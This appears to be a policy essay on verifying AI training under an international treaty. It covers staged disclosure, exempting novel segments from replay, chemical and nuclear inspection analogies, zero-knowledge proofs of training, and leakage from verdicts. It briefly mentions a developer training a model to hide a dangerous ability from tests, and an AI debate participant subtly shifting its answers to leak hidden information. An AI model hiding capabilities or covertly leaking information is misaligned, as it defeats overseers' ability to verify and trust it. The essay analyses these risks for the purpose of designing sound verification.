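A follower will accept early exposure only if it believes the leader will make concessions later. In 1946 the United States kept the decision about when to stop making bombs, so the Soviet Union had to rely on American goodwill. An AI treaty could instead set the conditions in advance. For example, inspectors might automatically gain the right to replay the leader's largest runs once they had completed a fixed number of checks in the follower's data centres without finding a violation. Someone other than the leader would have to certify the result.

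The leader can also commit to its records at the first stage by depositing fingerprints of them, which would prevent it from substituting harmless records later. It could still refuse to open the records. Under a stronger arrangement, the leader would encrypt them and divide the key among several other countries, which would release it once both sides had met the conditions. The leader would then have to trust those countries not to open the records early.

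Each side also needs assurance that the other will not leave the agreement once it has what it wanted. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires twelve months' notice of withdrawal, during which the departing state must give up its large clusters of AI chips or make them permanently inoperable. A state leaving to race ahead in AI would have strong reason to refuse. Scher and colleagues themselves cite North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

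They therefore mention stronger measures that negotiators could add. Each side could install switches that permanently shut down the other's chip clusters. New chips could require continuing approval from several countries, or the most important data centres could be located in third countries that could seize them. With such measures, the follower could punish a leader that stopped halfway, which the Soviet Union could not do in 1946. But each side could also use them to cripple the other in a crisis. The switches and chip approvals would depend on hardware that both sides trusted, and Cankaya doubts that two rival states can build advanced chips that both would trust.

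Staging works best when each step is small, neither side can gain a decisive advantage between steps, and both expect to benefit long after the final one. A treaty could also shorten the disclosure delay in stages. Replays might begin with records that are a year old, and the delay could fall by three months after each period without a violation. While the early limits are loose, discovering a violation late does little harm. As the limits tighten, a secret run becomes more valuable and the verifier needs fresher records, so the leader would face the most revealing inspections when it had also accepted the strictest limits.

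## Limiting replay to parts a follower already understands

A treaty could exempt the leader's newest methods from replay, whereas delay and staging only postpone when a follower sees them. The verifier would replay only segments of a training run that use methods the follower already has. Seeing a method in a replay doesn't shorten the leader's period of exclusive use if the follower would have had it working anyway.

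How much of a run is exempt depends on where the new method appears. A leader that uses a new data mixture only in the last fifth of training could exempt 200 of its 1,000 segments and open the other 800 to replay. But the network's design and the rule for adjusting its weights affect every step, so the developer of the first transformer would have had to exempt its entire run. The proposal therefore suits a leader whose advantage lies in one stage of training, but it does little for a follower that wants to hide its chips, because ordinary segments also record the hardware.

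### Finding out what the follower knows

Someone has to decide which methods the follower already has, and both sides have reason to mislead whoever decides. The follower gains by overstating what it knows, since each accepted claim opens more segments to replay, while the leader gains by understating what the follower knows. The leader also cannot ask whether the follower uses a certain method without describing that method.

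It is easy to show that a follower knows a published method. To prove that it already had an unpublished one, the follower could deposit fingerprints of its research notes before the leader declares a run and reveal the relevant note later. This would stop it from falsely claiming prior knowledge. But a judge who saw enough notes to rule on every segment would also learn what the follower had failed to discover, which a follower with an inflated reputation might prefer to hide.

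A cryptographic technique called private set intersection lets two parties see which entries their secret lists share without revealing the others. But it finds only exact matches, and two laboratories would rarely describe a training method in the same words. The follower could also fill its list with guesses. If it entered 1,000 techniques that its engineers had heard of but never got to work, the matches would show which ones the leader relied on.

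An AI system might handle differences in wording better. It could read both sides' records inside a sealed machine, recognise the same method under two names and report only the match. Both sides would have to trust its judgement, and if it opened the wrong segment by mistake, the leader could not make that segment secret again.

Even if a replay is correctly limited to methods the follower already knows, it can still harm the leader by showing which of those methods the leader chose after testing.

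### What the exemptions give away

A list of segments exempt from replay shows where in the run the leader does something new. Suppose a follower has narrowed the possible explanations for the leader's success to 16, two for each of eight stages of training. If the exemptions all fall in one stage, only two explanations remain. The list has given the follower three of the four bits it needed, without anyone replaying an exempt segment.

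The list would also show how much of its computing power the leader devotes to the new method. A list that grew over several runs would suggest that the leader was extending its lead, while an empty one would suggest that it had run out of new ideas. Daley warns that a series of summary reports can reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that states must consider what a rival's future software might infer from stored data. A list that looks harmless today could reveal more once the follower learns more about training.

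The leader could add decoys. If it exempted 400 segments and only 200 contained anything new, the follower would have a harder time finding the new parts. But the verifier would then have no access to 40% of the run, and a dishonest leader would have twice as many segments in which to hide a violation.

Keeping the list secret has a similar drawback. The verifier could draw from the whole run and be told "exempt" whenever it picked a protected segment. With 200 exemptions among 1,000 segments, 50 draws would reveal about ten protected positions. A sealed machine could skip those segments silently and report a verdict only on the rest, but then the verifier would not know how much of the run had gone unchecked.

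### Violations in the exempt part

Take a run of 1,000 segments, 10 of which break the rules, and a verifier that replays 50. If it draws them from the whole run, its chance of catching at least one violation is

1 − C(990, 50) / C(1000, 50) ≈ 0.40,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k segments from n. The table shows what happens when 200 segments are exempt and all 50 replays come from the other 800.

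| Location of the 10 violations | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| Anywhere, with no exemptions | 40% |
| All among the 800 open segments | 48% |
| Spread evenly, with 2 exempt and 8 open | 40% |
| All among the 200 exempt segments | 0% |

A violator chooses where the violation occurs and would choose the exempt part, so replaying all 800 open segments would still catch nothing. Deterrence fails too, because the rule that Cankaya uses multiplies the penalty by the chance of detection, and no penalty is large enough if that chance is zero. If violations fell at random instead, the exemption would make almost no difference, because the verifier would search the open part more thoroughly.

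An exemption also keeps inspectors from verifying where later weights came from. Replaying the next open segment can confirm that training continued correctly from its starting weights, but not that the exempt segment produced those weights. The developer might have trained them on forbidden data, or copied them from a forbidden model in another building. Tests on the finished model might reveal a dangerous ability, unless the developer trained the model to hide it.

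Exemptions would also weaken the search for undeclared runs. In the framework of Baker and colleagues, the verifier has to account for the use of all known AI data centres. A developer that could label a few weeks of computation as exempt could use that label to explain chips that were training something else. At a minimum, the verifier would have to know how much computation each exempt segment used. Replaying the exempt segments a year later would restore some deterrence, but violations would be discovered late, as with any delay.

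### Covering equipment without closing the building

Older treaties instead kept sensitive places open to inspection but restricted what inspectors could learn inside. The Chemical Weapons Convention calls this managed access. During a challenge inspection, the host may remove papers, cover equipment and displays, and log off computers. It may limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals on the treaty's lists, so that inspectors do not learn what else a plant makes. It may also open only some rooms in a sensitive building and let the inspectors choose which ones, so a violator cannot count on any particular room staying shut.

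A host that keeps something covered must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the item serves no banned purpose. It might lift part of the cover or let an inspector look in from the doorway. The exemption proposal includes no such duty, so the leader could withhold a fifth of its run from replay without having to give the verifier other evidence about that part.

Under managed access, the host can take up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive in the country to let them onto the site, which is long enough to remove some evidence. Replay is less vulnerable to this because the fingerprints fix the record before the verifier draws its sample. Peigné and colleagues also note that no state has ever invoked the convention's challenge mechanism, so nobody knows how well these rules would work against a host with something to hide.

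Uranium enrichment resembles AI training more closely. The same centrifuges can produce reactor fuel or bomb material, and their design is commercially valuable. The IAEA's 1972 standard inspection agreement lets a state ask for a boundary around a commercially sensitive step, with inspectors measuring the nuclear material that crosses that boundary. This was not enough for a centrifuge hall, because an operator could bring in undeclared uranium, or change the connections between centrifuges to enrich uranium further, while the accounts of declared material still balanced.

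The Hexapartite Safeguards Project worked on this problem from 1980 to 1983. Its participants were the United States, Japan, Australia, the three countries behind the enrichment company Urenco (Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands), and the inspectorates of the IAEA and Euratom. They agreed on a limited number of unannounced visits a year to the centrifuge halls. The operator had to admit inspectors within two hours of their request to enter.

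Inside, the inspectors could look at the pipes and valves, and check for equipment that would let an operator add or withdraw uranium at undeclared points. They could also measure radiation from the pipes for signs of highly enriched uranium. The centrifuge casings hid the rotors and bearings, and the operator could conceal running speeds and other process data. Two hours was enough time for the operator to cover sensitive items, but not to undo changes to the pipework.

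Holders of nuclear technology had a commercial reason to accept such visits. *Cooperative Oversight of Dangerous Technologies* describes safeguards as indispensable to international nuclear commerce. AI developers can sell worldwide without comparable inspection, so a treaty would have to create that incentive.

Shielding can also protect a latecomer. In 2004 Brazil, which was new to commercial enrichment, put panels around the centrifuges at its Resende plant and resisted the IAEA's request for full visual access. Brazil said the panels protected a superior design of its own, but some outside analysts suspected they hid a resemblance to Urenco's machines. The two sides agreed to keep the centrifuges covered and give inspectors a better view of the pipes and connections.

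In replay, the equivalent of a covered centrifuge would be a segment that the verifier can select but cannot read. Cankaya's design comes close, because it samples at random from everything the prover has committed to and lets only facts agreed in advance leave the sealed machines. Enrichment inspectors, however, could look for misuse in the pipes while the secret stayed inside the casing, and an AI rule may not allow that separation. If a treaty bans weapons research from the training data and the leader's main secret is its data, a checker must read the secret to enforce the rule. A cap on total computation is easier to enforce, since a meter can count operations without recording the method.

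### Limits on data and computation

Replay on hardware the prover trusts would keep the method away from the verifier's machines, and the verifier could still limit the data and computation of each task, as in the test from *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*. Such limits are hard to evade. Suppose the prover commits to one fixed copy of a model, and each task may bring in at most 2 megabytes of new data, enough for about a million tokens. Training on a trillion tokens would need about a million times as much. Splitting the training into steps that each use less than 2 megabytes of text would not get around the limit, because each step has to start from the weights the previous step produced, and those differ from the committed copy and so count as new data. For a model with a trillion weights, the weights and the optimiser's records might fill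 10 terabytes, five million times the limit.

By the same arithmetic, the test cannot clear an exempt segment, because the leader's novel segments are frontier training and would fail it. The test could still confirm that the rest of the data centre was not hosting a second large run, which would leave the exempt segments as one of the few places to hide a violation. The test also would not show what the small tasks produced, so a data centre could pass while its models generated training data for a hidden cluster elsewhere.

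A simpler variant restricts the traffic physically. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* describes data centres in which each rack of 72 chips has an outside connection capped at one gigabit per second. A router sends users' requests to racks at random, so a rack cannot easily pass intermediate results to another chosen rack. Training a model ten times the size of today's largest would need the memory of at least 36 racks, and the slow connections would force those racks to wait for each other. The design brief estimates that such a run would need at least 350 times as many chips, or take 350 times as long.

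That estimate is an engineering calculation, produced with the help of an AI model, for a system that nobody has built or attacked. It also depends on the cap, because a connection ten times as fast would cut the penalty to a tenth. Lucid Computing concedes that the guarantee is weaker for entirely new training methods and for models smaller than the current frontier. A leader might have a secret method that tolerates slow connections, and a follower could not rule that out.

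### Proofs for the novel segments

Zero-knowledge proofs are the most direct substitute for exempting segments from replay, because they could cover the segments that the leader refuses to open and still keep the method hidden from the verifier. The leader could then no longer safely hide violations in those segments. In the example with 200 novel segments and 10 violations among them, checking 10 of the 200 at random would catch at least one violation 41% of the time, and checking 50 would catch at least one 95% of the time.

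Under the proposal by Peigné and colleagues, the developer would publish fingerprints of selected intermediate results during training, and taps on the network would separately fingerprint the traffic between servers. When the verifier challenged a step, the developer would reload the saved weights, repeat the step on its own chips and give the results to a proof program. The program would compare these results with the fingerprints and recompute a random sample of the numbers in them. A sample of 4,605 numbers would almost certainly catch an error affecting at least 1% of the results, but would be more likely to miss cheating that altered fewer.

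Peigné and colleagues estimate that these preparations would add 2–10% to the cost of training, or $2–10 million on a $100 million run. Most of that would go toward making the chips round their results the same way every time. The proofs would cost extra. The recipe would stay private, though the verifier could infer the model's number of layers and approximate size.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* reports that a present-day prover takes two to four minutes to prove one step of a light form of fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on to a model of 3 to 13 billion weights. That is about 1,000 times as long as the step itself takes. Suppose a run has 1,000 segments of 1,000 steps each, and a violation fills every step of the segments it affects. The verifier then needs a proof of only one random step in each of 50 novel segments. If each proof takes 1,000 times as much computation as a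 step, the 50 proofs would take 5% as much computation as the whole run.

That figure holds only if full training is no harder to prove than light fine-tuning. Peigné and colleagues cite an estimate from Baker and colleagues that existing methods would multiply the computation needed for training by about 500,000. At that rate, the same 50 proofs would require 25 times the computation of the run. Sampling also saves less if violations are short. If only 10 steps in each violating segment broke the rules, 50 single-step proofs would have about a 2.5% chance of catching a violation.

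The proposed design would cover only dense pre-training, in which the model uses all its weights for every token. It does not yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which use a fraction of their weights at a time, or reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and reward. Leading developers rely on both, and their newest methods may well involve them. According to Peigné and colleagues, nobody has yet produced a proof of backpropagation, the calculation of how to change each weight, for even a million weights. They presumably mean in the number format that training chips use, since existing provers for fine-tuning convert the calculation to another format first. They call producing such a proof the riskiest milestone and say that failure would require a different protocol.

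The leader could also invent an operation that the proof program cannot express. The program is public and contains eight building blocks for the operations of a transformer training step. A new arrangement of familiar operations would stay hidden, but someone would have to add the invented operation to the program, and the request to add it would give away the same kind of clue as an exemption list.

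*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) examines checks that depend on answers from outside the computation, such as a doctor's judgement or a laboratory test. It cites earlier work showing that a verifier cannot always check such computations with much less effort than they took, even when nothing has to stay secret. Training that uses human ratings or live web pages also depends on outside answers. Raters could sign their ratings, but a signature would prove only who supplied a rating, so the verifier would still have to trust the rater's honesty. Similarly, under a rule against weapons research, a proof can show that a public classifier flagged few samples, but not that the classifier recognises every dangerous text.

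### Testing how much a check reveals

Researchers can measure what an observer learns from a verdict rather than assume the verdict is harmless. Daley describes recent work on minimal disclosure that measured and reduced leakage in six narrowly defined verification tasks. Daley also proposes a standard called *filterability*, which requires inspection systems to separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected party check what the verifier collected and kept.

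Small leaks can add up even when every answer is true. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) studies exchanges in which AI systems argue and cross-examine each other. A participant can shift its answers slightly enough that the task still goes well, while the exchange reveals more about a hidden hypothesis the longer it continues. Breaking off the exchange also reveals information. Debate differs from replay, but a verifier's machine could use the same method. If each of 50 replays leaked a tenth of a bit, the total would be five bits, more than the four a rival needs to pick the right explanation from 16.

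One remedy is to report a single verdict of "passed" or "failed" for the whole batch, which carries at most one bit, whereas separate verdicts on 50 segments can carry up to 50 bits. But after a failure, the verifier would still need to know which segment had failed before it could look for the cause.

Daley cautions that success in six limited tasks does not show that a whole inspection system could withstand a hostile state. A state can repeat its questions for years and combine the answers with other intelligence. Fifty clean verdicts alone might reveal nothing about a new training method, but a rival that also had power readings, satellite images and job advertisements could work out when the leader began using one.
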